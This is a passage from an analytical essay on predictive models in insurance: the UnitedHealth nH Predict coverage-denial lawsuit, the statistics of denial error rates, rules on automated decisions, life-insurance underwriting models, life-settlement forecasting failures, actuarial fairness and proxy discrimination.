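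Even by UnitedHealth's account, the forecast influences when a patient's coverage is reviewed. Suppose a patient needs 28 days of care and each review has a 5% chance of wrongly ending coverage. Over four reviews, the risk rises to 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. A forecast of early recovery brings the first review forward, which leaves time for more of them. Glennette Kell, another plaintiff, was in a nursing facility with pins in her leg and could not walk. The complaint says that she received three notices ending her coverage within 21 days. The second notice arrived the day before she won her first appeal, and she lost her appeal after the third.

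### Accurate on average, wrong as a limit

A forecast of average length of stay can be exactly right and still make a bad limit. Suppose that 100 similar patients need the following amounts of care:

| Patients | Days of care each needs | Days each loses if coverage ends on day 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 0 |
| 30 | 15 | 0 |
| 25 | 25 | 5 |
| 15 | 40 | 20 |

The average is 19.75 days, so a well-calibrated model predicts about 20. If the insurer stops paying on day 20, 40 of the 100 patients lose a total of 425 days of care they need, more than a fifth of the days all 100 need. Patients who recover early go home early, and the insurer does not pay for the days they do not use, so nothing offsets this loss.

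The limit would also distort later forecasts. If every patient leaves when coverage ends, the average stay in the records of these 100 patients is 15.5 days. A model trained on those records predicts 15.5 days for the next group, and if the insurer applies that as a limit too, the average falls to 13.7. Each forecast looks more accurate than it should because the insurer's rule has removed the long stays. The same kind of self-fulfilling prophecy affected predictions of death in intensive care. UnitedHealth denies ending coverage in this way, and no public data show whether naviHealth's six million records include stays that an insurer cut short.

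UnitedHealth has a reasonable case for managing length of stay. Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control costs, as the company points out, and a facility that earns a daily rate has a reason to keep patients longer than necessary. Past stays may therefore include unnecessary days, which would make forecasts based on them too long. A stay far longer than those of similar patients is a fair reason to review the case, but only an examination can show whether the patient is recovering slowly or staying without need.

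### What the court has decided

The plaintiffs sued in November 2023, and their amended complaint made seven claims under state law. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of them because federal Medicare law overrides most state law on Medicare Advantage plans. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith survived because a court can resolve them by reading the insurance documents. The duty of good faith forbids a party to undermine a contract that it formally keeps. UnitedHealthcare's documents state that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" on care. The court can decide whether the company kept that promise without determining whether Lokken needed more therapy or whether nH Predict forecasts well.

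Patients normally have to go through four levels of appeal before they can sue over Medicare benefits. None of the plaintiffs had, but Judge Tunheim waived the requirement. A judge takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true at this stage, and they alleged that UnitedHealth issued new denials to patients who won their appeals and paid the few claims that came close to a final ruling.

On 9 March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, some dating back to January 2017. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) covers how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. It also covers the savings UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth, the work of its internal AI Review Board, and performance and pay records for coordinators and medical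 directors. Elkins refused the plaintiffs the source code, the data and the medical guidelines behind the program. Without these, they cannot rebuild the model to test its accuracy, though their contract claims do not require that.

UnitedHealth had argued that documents from before July 2019, when it began using nH Predict, were irrelevant. Elkins disagreed, citing a Senate investigation which found that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after July 2019. The majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported the finding in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). Axios (2024) reported that the denial rates rose every year while UnitedHealthcare was automating its process. The timing suggests that the forecasts contributed, but UnitedHealth changed the company that reviewed its claims and the software at the same time, so the forecasts'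 effect cannot be determined from the rise alone.

Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth (renamed Home & Community Care in 2024), said that doctors make these decisions, "not AI", according to the trade publication Becker's in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The judge later extended UnitedHealth's deadline for handing over the documents to 29 April, and the company had by then produced over 60,000 pages, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*. The public may never see most of them, since such material stays private, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff in *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

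The plaintiffs still need the court's permission to represent other patients. In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave them until 31 December 2026 to ask for it and required the case to be ready for trial by December 2027. Those dates may be pushed back, because at a hearing on 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) gave the plaintiffs' experts another month and invited both sides to propose further extensions.

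The court also let UnitedHealth add a defence to the claim for damages, the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts do not second-guess prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs argue that patients overpaid for a plan in which doctors were supposed to decide coverage but a program did. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) calls the overpayment a "price premium". No court has yet ruled on whether nH Predict decided anyone's coverage.

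### The alleged 90% error rate

The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth knew its model had a 90% error rate, a figure that news reports have repeated. The complaint bases the figure on appeals, in which patients allegedly got more than 90% of denials reversed. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies this and suggests that the figure describes the whole Medicare Advantage market, not the company's own plans.

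Even if the figure is right, it describes only the denials that patients challenged. Let a be the share of denials that patients appeal and r the share of those appeals that succeed. Assume for now that every reversed denial was wrong and every upheld one was right. The error rate e among all denials then lies between two limits:

a × r ≤ e ≤ a × r + (1 − a)

The lower limit applies if every denial that nobody appealed was correct, and the upper limit if every one was wrong. The complaint gives an appeal rate of roughly 0.2%, but its footnote cites a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which mostly cover people under 65 who buy their own insurance. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, and that patients appealed about 12% of these denials and won more than 80% of the appeals.

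| | Figures in the complaint | Medicare Advantage, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Denials appealed | 0.2% | 12% |
| Appeals that succeeded | 90% | 80% |
| Lowest possible error rate | 0.18% | 9.6% |
| Highest possible error rate | 99.98% | 97.6% |

The complaint's figures are compatible with almost any error rate. The Medicare Advantage figures show that insurers or outside reviewers reversed about 307,000 denials in a single year, or 9.6% of 3.2 million. The overall error rate depends on how many of the 88% of denials that nobody appealed were also wrong. If 10% of those were wrong, the overall rate was 18%, and if 40% were wrong, it was 45%. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, which points to the lower end, but a confused patient who has just had a stroke may not appeal even with a strong case.

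It is also doubtful that appeal results show which denials were wrong. A doctor may win an appeal by sending records the insurer lacked, in which case the original decision was reasonable given what the insurer knew. Reviewers can also uphold a wrong decision. Lokken, Carol Clemens and Frank Perry all lost appeals. Clemens's reviewers decided within a day that she no longer needed rehabilitation, although she could not walk unaided or eat solid food, according to the complaint. Days after she went home, she fell and was back in hospital with bleeding in the brain. If her denial was wrong, the reviewers missed a serious error.

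Reviewing a random sample of denials avoids the bias that comes from counting only those that were appealed. In 2022 the Office of Inspector General, the watchdog of the US health department, published a review of 250 denials by 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers and found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The denials came from one week in June 2019, the month before UnitedHealth began using nH Predict, so they offer a baseline for the industry but don't show how the program performed. They also concerned approval in advance, while most of the lawsuit is about ending stays that have already begun.

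None of these figures measures the accuracy of nH Predict, because a doctor can wrongly refuse coverage after an accurate forecast or correctly extend it after a poor one. Measuring its accuracy would require patients whose coverage did not depend on the forecast, and clinicians who had not seen it to judge when each patient was ready to leave.

### What makes a human review real

UnitedHealth's defence depends heavily on how its medical directors review each case, but a doctor's signature shows only that the doctor approved the decision.

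Doctors need time to review a claim properly. Another insurer, Cigna, faces a lawsuit over its PxDx system, which allegedly let its doctors reject claims in batches at about one a second, too fast to open a file. naviHealth has about 16 coordinators for each medical director, but the number of cases they refer is not public. If each coordinator referred two cases a day, a director would have 15 minutes per case in an eight-hour day, which might be enough for a simple one.

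Reviewers also need the right information. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth did not review the therapist's notes describing Lokken's weakness. UnitedHealth says its directors review each member's clinical information. Withholding the forecast from the directors would guard against automation bias, but they would still not be fully independent, because coordinators who have seen the forecast choose which cases to refer and when.

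The reviewer must have the authority to change the outcome and must not be penalised for using it. Under naviHealth's written rules, a coordinator can extend coverage alone but needs a doctor to end it, which favours the patient. But a coordinator who risks dismissal for extending coverage past the predicted date cannot freely use that authority. The pay and performance records that Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce are therefore better evidence of whether coordinators can use it than the written procedure is.

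An auditor could also test the review itself. If doctors judge each patient on their condition, coverage should end at varying distances from the predicted date, with some patients staying much longer. If the end dates cluster tightly around the forecast, it is probably acting as a limit. Scheduling reviews for the predicted date would cause some clustering too, so the auditor should compare these patients with others whose review dates staff set without the forecast. Another test is to give reviewers some cases with deliberately wrong forecasts and count how often they notice. How often reviewers overrule the program is harder to interpret, since a low rate may mean that they aren't checking its forecasts or that the forecasts are good. A low rate combined with many successful appeals would suggest that reviewers are missing errors.

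### Medicare rules and state laws

Under federal rules that took effect in 2024, a Medicare Advantage insurer must apply Medicare's own coverage criteria and consider the patient's history, the treating doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. A doctor or another professional with relevant expertise must review the case before the insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. In February 2024, the federal agency that runs Medicare issued guidance that included an example closely matching nH Predict. Under the guidance, an insurer may use an algorithm to predict length of stay, but it may not end a patient's care on that prediction alone, and it must reassess the patient's condition before it sends the notice that coverage will end.

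These rules specify what a reviewer must consider, but they set no minimum review time and do not ban targets tied to a forecast. Many of the denials in the Lokken case also date from before 2024. Because Medicare law overrides the state laws under which patients usually sue insurers, enforcement depends mainly on the agency's audits. *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care for Vulnerable Seniors*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, announced that the two senators, a Democrat and a Republican, had demanded records from UnitedHealthcare, CVS and Humana.

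California went further with its Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025. Software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and only a licensed doctor or another competent health professional may make that decision. A 2025 Arizona law requires a medical director to review each such denial personally and use independent judgement. However, federal law probably overrides both laws for Medicare Advantage patients, for the same reason that it defeated most of the claims in Lokken, where three of the patients lived in California.

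The California law also forbids a tool to base its determination solely on group data. The sensible reading is that the tool must consider the patient's own records and circumstances, since a strict reading would prohibit every forecast, because any forecast for one patient comes from what happened to others. The sensible reading would rule out a fixed number of days for everyone with a broken hip but permit a detailed model, even though the average it predicts can still be wrong for 40 patients in 100.

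### Automated decisions in European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the decision uses health data, an organisation can rely only on explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Where a contract or consent permits the decision, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

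An organisation doesn't necessarily avoid the EU's rules on decisions based "solely" on automated processing by having an employee sign each one. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities in 2018 require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The Court of Justice of the European Union further limited the exception in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan and sent it to a bank, which refused the loan. The agency argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the number was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it.

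Without that ruling, the agency could have said that it made no decision, while the bank could not have explained the score. The same reasoning would apply to a company that supplies a recovery forecast or a survival prediction. If an insurer's doctors drew strongly on the forecast, it would count as the decision, and Article 22 would apply even though a doctor had signed the letter. An insurer in UnitedHealth's position would reply that its doctors did not draw on the forecast at all. The court did not define "strongly", so the dispute would again depend on evidence of how the reviewers worked.

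European patients would also have a better chance of finding out how the decision was made. Kell asked for the name of the doctor who had ended her coverage, and the complaint says UnitedHealth refused to give it. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in an Austrian credit case that a person subject to an automated decision has a right to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles used. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

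German law treats approvals and refusals differently, much as naviHealth's rules do. It lets an insurer decide a claim automatically if the insurer grants what the customer asked for. This is a sensible way to save reviewers' time, because a wrong refusal can keep a patient from recovering, while a wrong approval costs the insurer some money.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses of AI includes triaging emergency patients, assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance, and assessing the health risks posed by people entering the EU. The EU has delayed the start of the duties for these uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. From then on, developers will have to design such systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against automation bias and override the output. Organisations that use the systems will have to assign oversight to people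 with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They will also have to tell those affected that they use such a system, and explain its role in a decision on request. The Act sets no minimum time for a review and does not expressly forbid employers from penalising staff who override the system.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses might not cover a tool like nH Predict when a private insurer uses it. The entry for private insurance covers risk assessment and pricing, and deciding when to stop paying for a stay is arguably neither. A public health insurer's use would probably be on the list, because another entry covers decisions by or on behalf of public authorities on essential benefits, including health care. The Act exempts some listed systems that only prepare a human's assessment, but not systems that profile individuals, and forecasting one patient's recovery is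 profiling.

Simple scores probably fall outside the Act, because its definition of AI does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. A hospital that used a neural network to allocate ventilators would have to meet all these duties, but one that added up SOFA points probably would not, even though the points predicted survival less well and the decision for the patient was the same.

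## Life insurance premiums and predicted survival

Life insurers openly base their prices on how long each customer is likely to live, and they have good reasons to. They need only a prognosis, not an estimate of treatment benefit, because they are not choosing a treatment. The price they charge does not affect when the customer dies, whereas acting on a prediction of death in intensive care can make it come true. An insurer with thousands of policies also needs accurate predictions only for groups of customers, not for each one.

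### A model that outperformed underwriters

Underwriting is how an insurer assesses an applicant's risk to decide whether to accept them and at what price. Traditionally, underwriters add or subtract points for factors such as cholesterol, family history and driving record, then put the applicant in one of several price classes. *Transforming Underwriting in the Life Insurance Industry* (Maier, Carlotto and colleagues, 2019) describes the survival model they built to assess applicants' risk at MassMutual, a large American life insurer.

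The model was trained on 908,000 applications from 1999 to 2014 for which the insurer had ordered laboratory tests. The records covered 9.16 million person-years, during which 15,700 applicants died. The insurer's claims showed only the deaths of people with active policies, so it also obtained death records for applicants who had never bought a policy or had cancelled one.

The model is a random survival forest, which combines many decision trees. It uses nearly 60 inputs, mainly body measurements, blood and urine tests, and answers about medical history, to estimate the accumulated risk of death over ten years. It then converts this estimate into a score from 0 to 100 that ranks applicants against others of the same sex, age band and smoking status. A 55-year-old man who scores 87 has a lower risk than another man of that age who scores 53, but not necessarily the same risk as a 35-year-old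 woman who scores 87.

To compare the model with human underwriters, the researchers had it reclassify about 650,000 past applications. Among applicants with the same application year, age, sex and smoking status, it had to put as many people in each price class as the underwriters had. After 15 years, its best non-smoking class would have had 6% fewer deaths than the class the underwriters chose. A class chosen by a Cox model would have had 8% more deaths than the underwriters' class, and one chosen at random 57% more.

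The underwriters also noticed risks that the model missed. Applicants whom the model put in its best class but underwriters rated below standard died at 1.77 times the rate of the underwriters' best class, after adjusting for age, sex and smoking. The ratio was 2.26 for applicants whom underwriters put in the best class but the model rated below standard, and lowest, at 0.84, for those whom both put in the best class. The researchers worked for MassMutual. They tested the model on the same period as its training data and assumed that nobody cancelled a policy, so the 6% may not hold exactly for new customers.

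MassMutual kept the share of applicants in each risk class the same as before because its prices assumed those shares. The model ranks applicants, while past death rates determine what each class pays. Thousands of rules can worsen an offer, for example if the applicant is very overweight. An underwriter can override a rule or ask for more information. By 2019, the company used the system for 90% of applications for cover of up to $3 million from people aged 17 to 59. Some applicants got their policies more than 25% faster.

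### Why a hospital model cannot set the premium

Hospitals hold survival predictions for many people who apply for life insurance, but an insurer could not simply use them to set premiums. Suppose a 45-year-old man just discharged after pneumonia applies for ten years of cover worth €100,000, and a hospital model gives him a 2% risk of dying within 90 days. Ten years contain about 40 such periods, so an insurer that assumed the risk stayed constant would estimate his chance of dying during the policy at 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or 55%. Ignoring interest and costs, it would charge him €55,000. If four in 100 people like him actually die within ten years, the premium should be €4,000.

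A predicted 2% risk of death may be perfectly calibrated for the 90 days it covers, but it is not a sound basis for a life insurance premium because the patient's risk falls once he has recovered. Statisticians faced a similar problem with the UK liver score. They lacked longer-term data, so they extended short-term death rates over five years.

Even with a longer prediction horizon, a hospital model would be poorly suited to life insurance because it was trained on patients ill enough to be in hospital, while applicants are mostly healthy. A blood value that indicates high risk in one group may mean little in the other. Hospital records also reflect doctors' decisions to withdraw life support, which are irrelevant to an applicant at home.

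Errors also cost an insurer more than you would expect from their average, because customers can refuse an offer. Suppose 1,000 people apply for five years of cover worth €100,000, and each has a 2% risk of dying in that time. A miscalibrated model estimates the risk at 1% for half of them and 3% for the other half. Competitors charge everyone the correct price.

| | Half rated too low | Half rated too high |
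|---|---|---|
| True risk | 2% | 2% |
| Predicted risk | 1% | 3% |
| Premium offered | €1,000 | €3,000 |
| Competitors' premium | €2,000 | €2,000 |
| Applicants who buy | 500 | 0 |

The average prediction matches the death rate among the 1,000 applicants. But only the applicants offered underpriced policies buy them, so the insurer collects €500,000 in premiums and pays out €1 million for ten deaths. A hospital that overestimates some patients' risks and underestimates others' does not face this problem, because its patients do not opt in or out based on their scores.

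An insurer can still learn from hospital data. Many inputs to MassMutual's model, such as creatinine and blood pressure, are measurements that doctors also use. But an insurer has to fit its model to the deaths of its own applicants over its own time horizon.

### Life expectancies that were too short

Investors in existing American life insurance policies repeatedly paid for survival forecasts that were wrong. An investor buys a policy from the person it insures, takes over the premiums and collects the payout when that person dies. These sales, called life settlements, grew out of the AIDS epidemic of the 1980s, when many patients sold their policies to pay for treatment. Xu's *Dating Death* (2019) puts the value of policies sold to investors at $2 billion to $3 billion a year.

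The price depends on the predicted date of death. Firms called medical underwriters take death rates from a table for the person's age, sex and smoking status and multiply them by a factor for that person's health. With these rates, and an annual return r that the investor wants, the price is:

price = Σ [P(death in year i) × payout − P(alive after i years) × premium] / (1 + r)ⁱ

This example uses a policy that pays $1 million and costs $30,000 a year up to and including the year of death, and an investor who wants a 10% return. It treats the date of death as certain to keep the sums simple.

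| Insured person dies after | Value of the policy to the investor |
|---|---|
| 10 years | $201,000 |
| 12 years | $114,000 |
| 15 years | $11,000 |

An investor who buys a life insurance policy using a life expectancy of ten years when the correct figure is twelve pays 76% too much. In 2008 the medical underwriter 21st Services lengthened its life expectancy estimates, in some cases by more than 20%, and its competitor AVS lengthened its estimates by about 10%, according to ThinkAdvisor's *How will longer life expectancy estimates impact settlements?* (2008). A few weeks later, ThinkAdvisor's *Exec* (2009) reported that some portfolios had lost much of their supposed value and that their holders were seeking money to pay the premiums.

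Part of the error came from using tables for the wrong purpose. Vincent Granieri, chief actuary of 21st Services, explained that life insurers' actuaries cautiously assume people will die somewhat earlier, since early deaths cost insurers money. Investors in life settlements lose money when people live longer, so the same assumption leads them to underestimate their risk. Data on very old people were also limited. Xu notes that among insured people in their eighties, there were only about 62% as many deaths as a standard 2008 table predicted.

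The other part came from incentives. A shorter life expectancy estimate raises the policy's price, which benefits the seller and the brokers who earn a commission on the sale. Michael Fasano, who ran a competing medical underwriter, told ThinkAdvisor that some brokers shopped around for short estimates, and that underwriters' estimates had differed by as much as 25% to 30%. Even if underwriters' estimates were unbiased overall, choosing the shortest ones would bias the estimates used in sales.

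Medical underwriters' own reports hid the problem. Two underwriters reported that deaths in 2008 to 2010 were 94% to 98% of the number they expected, but they had recalculated the expected number with their latest methods. Their figures therefore tested those methods rather than the estimates that investors had paid for. The funds that owned the policies recorded far fewer deaths than expected. Life Bond recorded 34% of the expected number in 2009, and the Royal Bank of Scotland recorded 45% in 2012.

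The SEC (2012), the American financial regulator, accused Life Partners, a Texas broker of life settlements, of hiding from shareholders that its life expectancy estimates were systematically too short. A doctor with no actuarial training had produced them since 1999. Meanwhile, the chairman had sold about $11.5 million of company stock. A jury found the company and two executives liable for fraud. The trial judge set that verdict aside, but an appeals court restored it, according to Justia's *SEC v. Life Partners Holdings, Inc* (2017).

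Life Partners replied that the estimates were for people with HIV, who lived far longer than expected because of new medicine, and that the whole industry had made the same mistake. InsuranceNewsNet's *Life Partners blames SEC suit critical articles for hefty losses* reports that the company cited the insurer AIG, which had written down its own portfolio by $621 million. The defence has some force because new treatments can make any forecast obsolete, as better antibiotics may have done to the Riyadh program's thresholds. But it does not excuse the company for staying silent about the error once it knew.

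### Paying for your own risk or sharing it

Even when a survival forecast is accurate, people can disagree about whether those with a higher risk should pay more. Actuarial fairness is the view that they should. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) quotes the philosopher Xavier Landes, for whom "individuals should pay premiums that reflect the risks they bring" to the pool. Solidarity is the opposing view that people with different risks should pay the same, because nobody should pay extra for an illness they did not choose.

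The practical argument for actuarial fairness is adverse selection. Suppose 900 healthy people have a 2% risk of dying during a policy, and 100 ill people have a 22% risk. The average risk is 4%, so a single price for €100,000 of cover would be €4,000, twice the expected claim for a healthy person. If half the healthy people leave, the average risk rises to 5.6% and the price to about €5,600, which gives the remaining healthy people more reason to leave. Once they have all left, the ill pay €22,000 each, as they would have under actuarial fairness, and the healthy have no cover from this insurer.

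This argument depends on people being free to leave. If the law requires everyone to join, as it does for health insurance in many countries, the healthy cannot leave and insurers can keep charging everyone the same price. Many people will also pay somewhat more than their expected cost for security, so a voluntary pool can survive a moderate subsidy from low-risk to high-risk members. Adverse selection therefore limits how much risk a voluntary market can share, but it does not show that sharing is unfair.

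Defenders of actuarial fairness also argue on moral grounds that people should not have to pay for risks other people take. This argument works for smoking, although addiction and upbringing complicate it. It fails for inherited disease. *Better Together?* (2021) points out that actuarial fairness does not depend on who is responsible for a risk, since the threat of adverse selection pushes insurers to charge more for any higher risk.

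Insurers also cannot deliver what actuarial fairness promises, which is that everyone pays for their own risk. Nobody can observe an individual's risk, and equally good models give the same person different figures. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* concludes that nobody can test whether a premium meets this standard. An insurer can test only whether its premiums are calibrated for groups of customers. If an applicant pays more because one model put her in a worse class than another would have, the insurer cannot truthfully tell her that the premium simply reflects her own risk.

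If life insurers charged everyone the same rate, healthy people on low incomes could subsidise large policies for wealthy people who are ill, because people choose how much cover to buy and the rich buy more. The case for sharing risk this way is much stronger when the cover is modest and people need it to get something else, such as a home loan.

### Life cover, annuities and health insurance

A poor prognosis raises the price of life cover, but it should also raise the yearly income from an annuity, which pays until death and so loses the insurer money when customers live long. If €100,000 buys everyone €5,000 a year, based on an average survival of 20 years, someone with severe lung disease who lives eight more years gets back €40,000, while a healthy person who lives 30 more gets €150,000. The single rate transfers money from the ill to the healthy. Actuarially fair pricing benefits the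 ill in this case, and British insurers sell "enhanced" annuities that pay them more.

Annuity sellers also have to forecast who will buy. *Optimal Retirement Tontines for the 21st Century* (2013) describes an English government loan of 1693 that shared its payments among the surviving members of a group. The paper finds that, among 1,013 members, far more survived than the promoters had projected. The projections may have been based on the general population, whereas investors had put forward healthy people. Some participants later complained of fraud because so few members were dying.

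Since 21 December 2012, EU insurers have had to offer men and women the same prices on new life insurance and annuity contracts, even though sex is one of the strongest predictors of survival. Women therefore pay more for life cover than their death rates would justify, and men get less from annuities.

In health insurance, lawmakers have mostly chosen to have healthy people share the costs of the sick. Since 2014, US law has barred insurers from refusing people or charging them more because of their health when they buy cover individually or through a small employer. Premiums for these plans may vary only with age, tobacco use, location and family size. Germany's public health insurers base contributions on income, and Dutch insurers must accept everyone for the basic package at the same price.

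Dutch health insurers cannot charge sick customers higher premiums. To keep them from losing money on these customers, a national fund pays insurers more for customers with higher predicted costs. This arrangement needs good predictions just as much as actuarial pricing does, so a society can reject risk-based premiums and still use risk models.

### Proxies and the rules against them

Removing a characteristic from a model does not remove its influence if other variables are correlated with it, an effect called proxy discrimination. Suppose the law forbids pricing by sex, men have a 3% risk of death and women 2%, and occupation has no effect on survival. If 90% of builders are men and 90% of nurses are women, a model that uses only occupation predicts a risk of 2.9% for builders and 2.1% for nurses, because occupation is correlated with sex. A woman who works as a builder then pays almost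 the male price.

One remedy is to estimate the risk for men and women separately and then average the two estimates in the same proportions for everybody. With equal numbers of men and women, builders and nurses would both pay for a 2.5% risk. The insurer must know its customers' sex to do this. It would likewise need to know their race to apply the remedy to race, which MassMutual deliberately left out of its model. An insurer that never records race cannot charge by it directly, but it also cannot easily check whether its prices depend on race indirectly.

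Regulators often propose testing whether a model treats groups equally, but the common tests do not measure proxy discrimination, in which a permitted factor stands in for a protected one such as sex. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) constructs a case with no proxy discrimination in which the ordinary price fails all three of the most popular tests of group fairness. One of them, statistical parity, requires every group to have the same distribution of prices. If a larger share of men than women smoke, a price based only on smoking fails this test, even though smoking itself raises the risk of death and is not standing in for sex.

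The data insurers now use make proxies more likely. *AI-Enabled Underwriting Brings New Challenges for Life Insurance* (Filabi and Duffy, 2021) lists credit records, criminal history and social media among the sources, and reports that New York's regulator had found insurers using home ownership and education. The state insurance commissioners' model law allows insurers to charge different prices if the differences rest on sound actuarial principles. A credit score passes that test if it predicts death, even if past discrimination explains part of the link.

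These sources let an insurer skip the medical examination. *Declined by a machine?* (Salangsang, 2026) gives the example of a 44-year-old half-marathon runner who applies without an examination and gets a surcharge with no explanation. The model may have misread a prescription, since pharmacy records show which drug a person received but not why. An antidepressant taken for migraine can look like treatment for a mood disorder.

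Colorado has gone furthest in response. Senate Bill 21-169, passed in 2021, forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, or models built on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and several other characteristics. Since late 2023, life insurers have had to follow the state's rules on governing these models and confirm every year that they comply. In October 2025 Colorado extended the rules to car and health insurers. According to Salangsang, a rule that would require statistical tests of underwriting results by race and ethnicity was still a draft as of August 2026, so insurers have to document their models but do not yet have to prove equal treatment through such tests.

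New York's July 2024 guidance expects an insurer that rejects an applicant or charges them more because of outside data or an AI system to disclose all the information behind the decision, including its specific source. The insurer cannot withhold this information on the grounds that a supplier's model is secret. An applicant could then find an error, such as a misread prescription, and dispute it.

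The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), made up of state regulators, has tested a common set of questions for examining how insurers use AI. According to NAIC (2026), 12 states joined a pilot that began in March 2026 and was due to run until September. Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2026) names Colorado, California and Connecticut among them. In the summer, NAIC renamed the tool the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* explains that the tool gives regulators a common way to collect evidence but is not a certification, a rating or a new law. As of August, NAIC planned two rounds of public comment, with adoption at its fall national meeting.

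Connecticut has since proposed its own rules. Insurers there would have to keep testing their AI systems and be able to halt any unauthorised actions the systems take, according to *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 4 December 2026).

### Past cancer and loan insurance

Many European lenders expect borrowers to have life cover, so a high premium or a refusal can prevent a former cancer patient from buying a home. Several countries therefore limit how long an insurer may take the illness into account, a rule that campaigners call the right to be forgotten. Since 2022, the limit in France has been five years after the end of treatment, provided there has been no relapse. French insurers may not ask about health for home loans of up to €200,000 per person that end before the borrower turns 60. Spain adopted a five-year limit in 2023. Italy's limit,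 in force since January 2024, is ten years, or five for people who fell ill before 21.

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive requires every member state to limit how long insurers can use a past cancer diagnosis, to no more than 15 years after the end of treatment. States have to apply the limit from 20 November 2026. It covers insurance linked to consumer loans but not to mortgages, so home buyers still depend on national law.

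Insurers can object that some cancers raise the risk of death for longer than these limits, and that other customers have to pay the difference. The extra cost to each customer is small if few borrowers are affected. Suppose one borrower in 100 has survived cancer and has a risk of dying during the loan two percentage points higher than everyone else's. For €100,000 of cover, that extra risk would cost the survivor €2,000 if they paid for it alone, or €20 per borrower if everyone shared it. Adverse selection is also weaker here than in ordinary life insurance, because the loan limits how much cover a survivor can buy.

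Using a survival model could unintentionally undermine these rules. A hospital's prediction based on a patient's full record reflects an old cancer diagnosis, and a pharmacy record of the drugs used to treat the cancer may reflect it too. If an insurer deleted the diagnosis but kept the prediction, it would still be charging the patient for the cancer.

### What patients tell their doctors

Boud and Hussein (2025), in *Significant Risks and Responsibilities in the Clinical Use of AI Predictive Models*, a letter to a medical journal, warn that hospital predictions could reach American life insurers. The federal law on medical privacy does not bind these insurers, and they may request an applicant's full records with consent, which someone who wants a policy can hardly refuse. Boud and Hussein were responding to a COVID-19 model. Only 21% to 25% of the patients it predicted would die did die,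 so an insurer that accepted such predictions would overcharge most of the people who had one in their records. The letter gives no case of a prediction reaching an insurer.

Patients who fear this have a reason to hide symptoms, refuse tests or avoid treatment that would leave a record. The evidence of how many would do so is only indirect. *How Patients Distinguish Between Clinical and Administrative Predictive Models in Health Care* (2024) surveyed 1,488 American adults in late 2021 about six uses of prediction.

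| What the model predicts | Comfortable with it |
|---|---|
| Stroke in an emergency | 55.8% |
| Colon cancer | 52.3% |
| Sepsis | 50.6% |
| Eligibility for a kidney transplant | 46.5% |
| Missed appointments | 36.6% |
| Whether the patient will pay the bill | 21.6% |

The survey did not ask about insurers, but an insurer's use of a medical score is more like predicting bill payment than diagnosing a stroke. Respondents who had experienced discrimination in health care had about half the odds of being comfortable with the two administrative uses. Those who found their health system's privacy policies clear were more comfortable with both administrative and clinical uses.

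The paper also cites earlier research in which patients who had experienced discrimination were more likely to withhold information from their doctors. Their records then contain less information, so models trained on those records predict less accurately for people like them, which gives them more reason for distrust. If insurers could see the predictions, the same people might also pay more for life insurance.

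Insurers need some access to medical records, because otherwise people who know they are seriously ill could buy large policies at the price healthy people pay. But this reason applies only to information the applicant has. Patients often don't know that a hospital model has scored them, and they can't take advantage of a score they have never seen. A rule could therefore let insurers ask for diagnoses and test results but bar them from using hospital predictions. The rule would have to bind every insurer, since one that used the scores could attract the customers with the best ones and leave the rest to its competitors.

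## Health forecasts in immigration decisions

Immigration authorities can turn away people with a poor health outlook, whom life insurers would charge more. American law bars immigrants who are likely to become a "public charge", which broadly means someone who depends on the government for support. In November 2025 the State Department told visa officers to ask whether an applicant with a chronic illness can pay for care over "his entire expected lifespan". A survival model could in principle estimate that lifespan, but American visa officers make their own estimates, and there is no public record of any immigration authority using such a model.

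### The cable of November 2025

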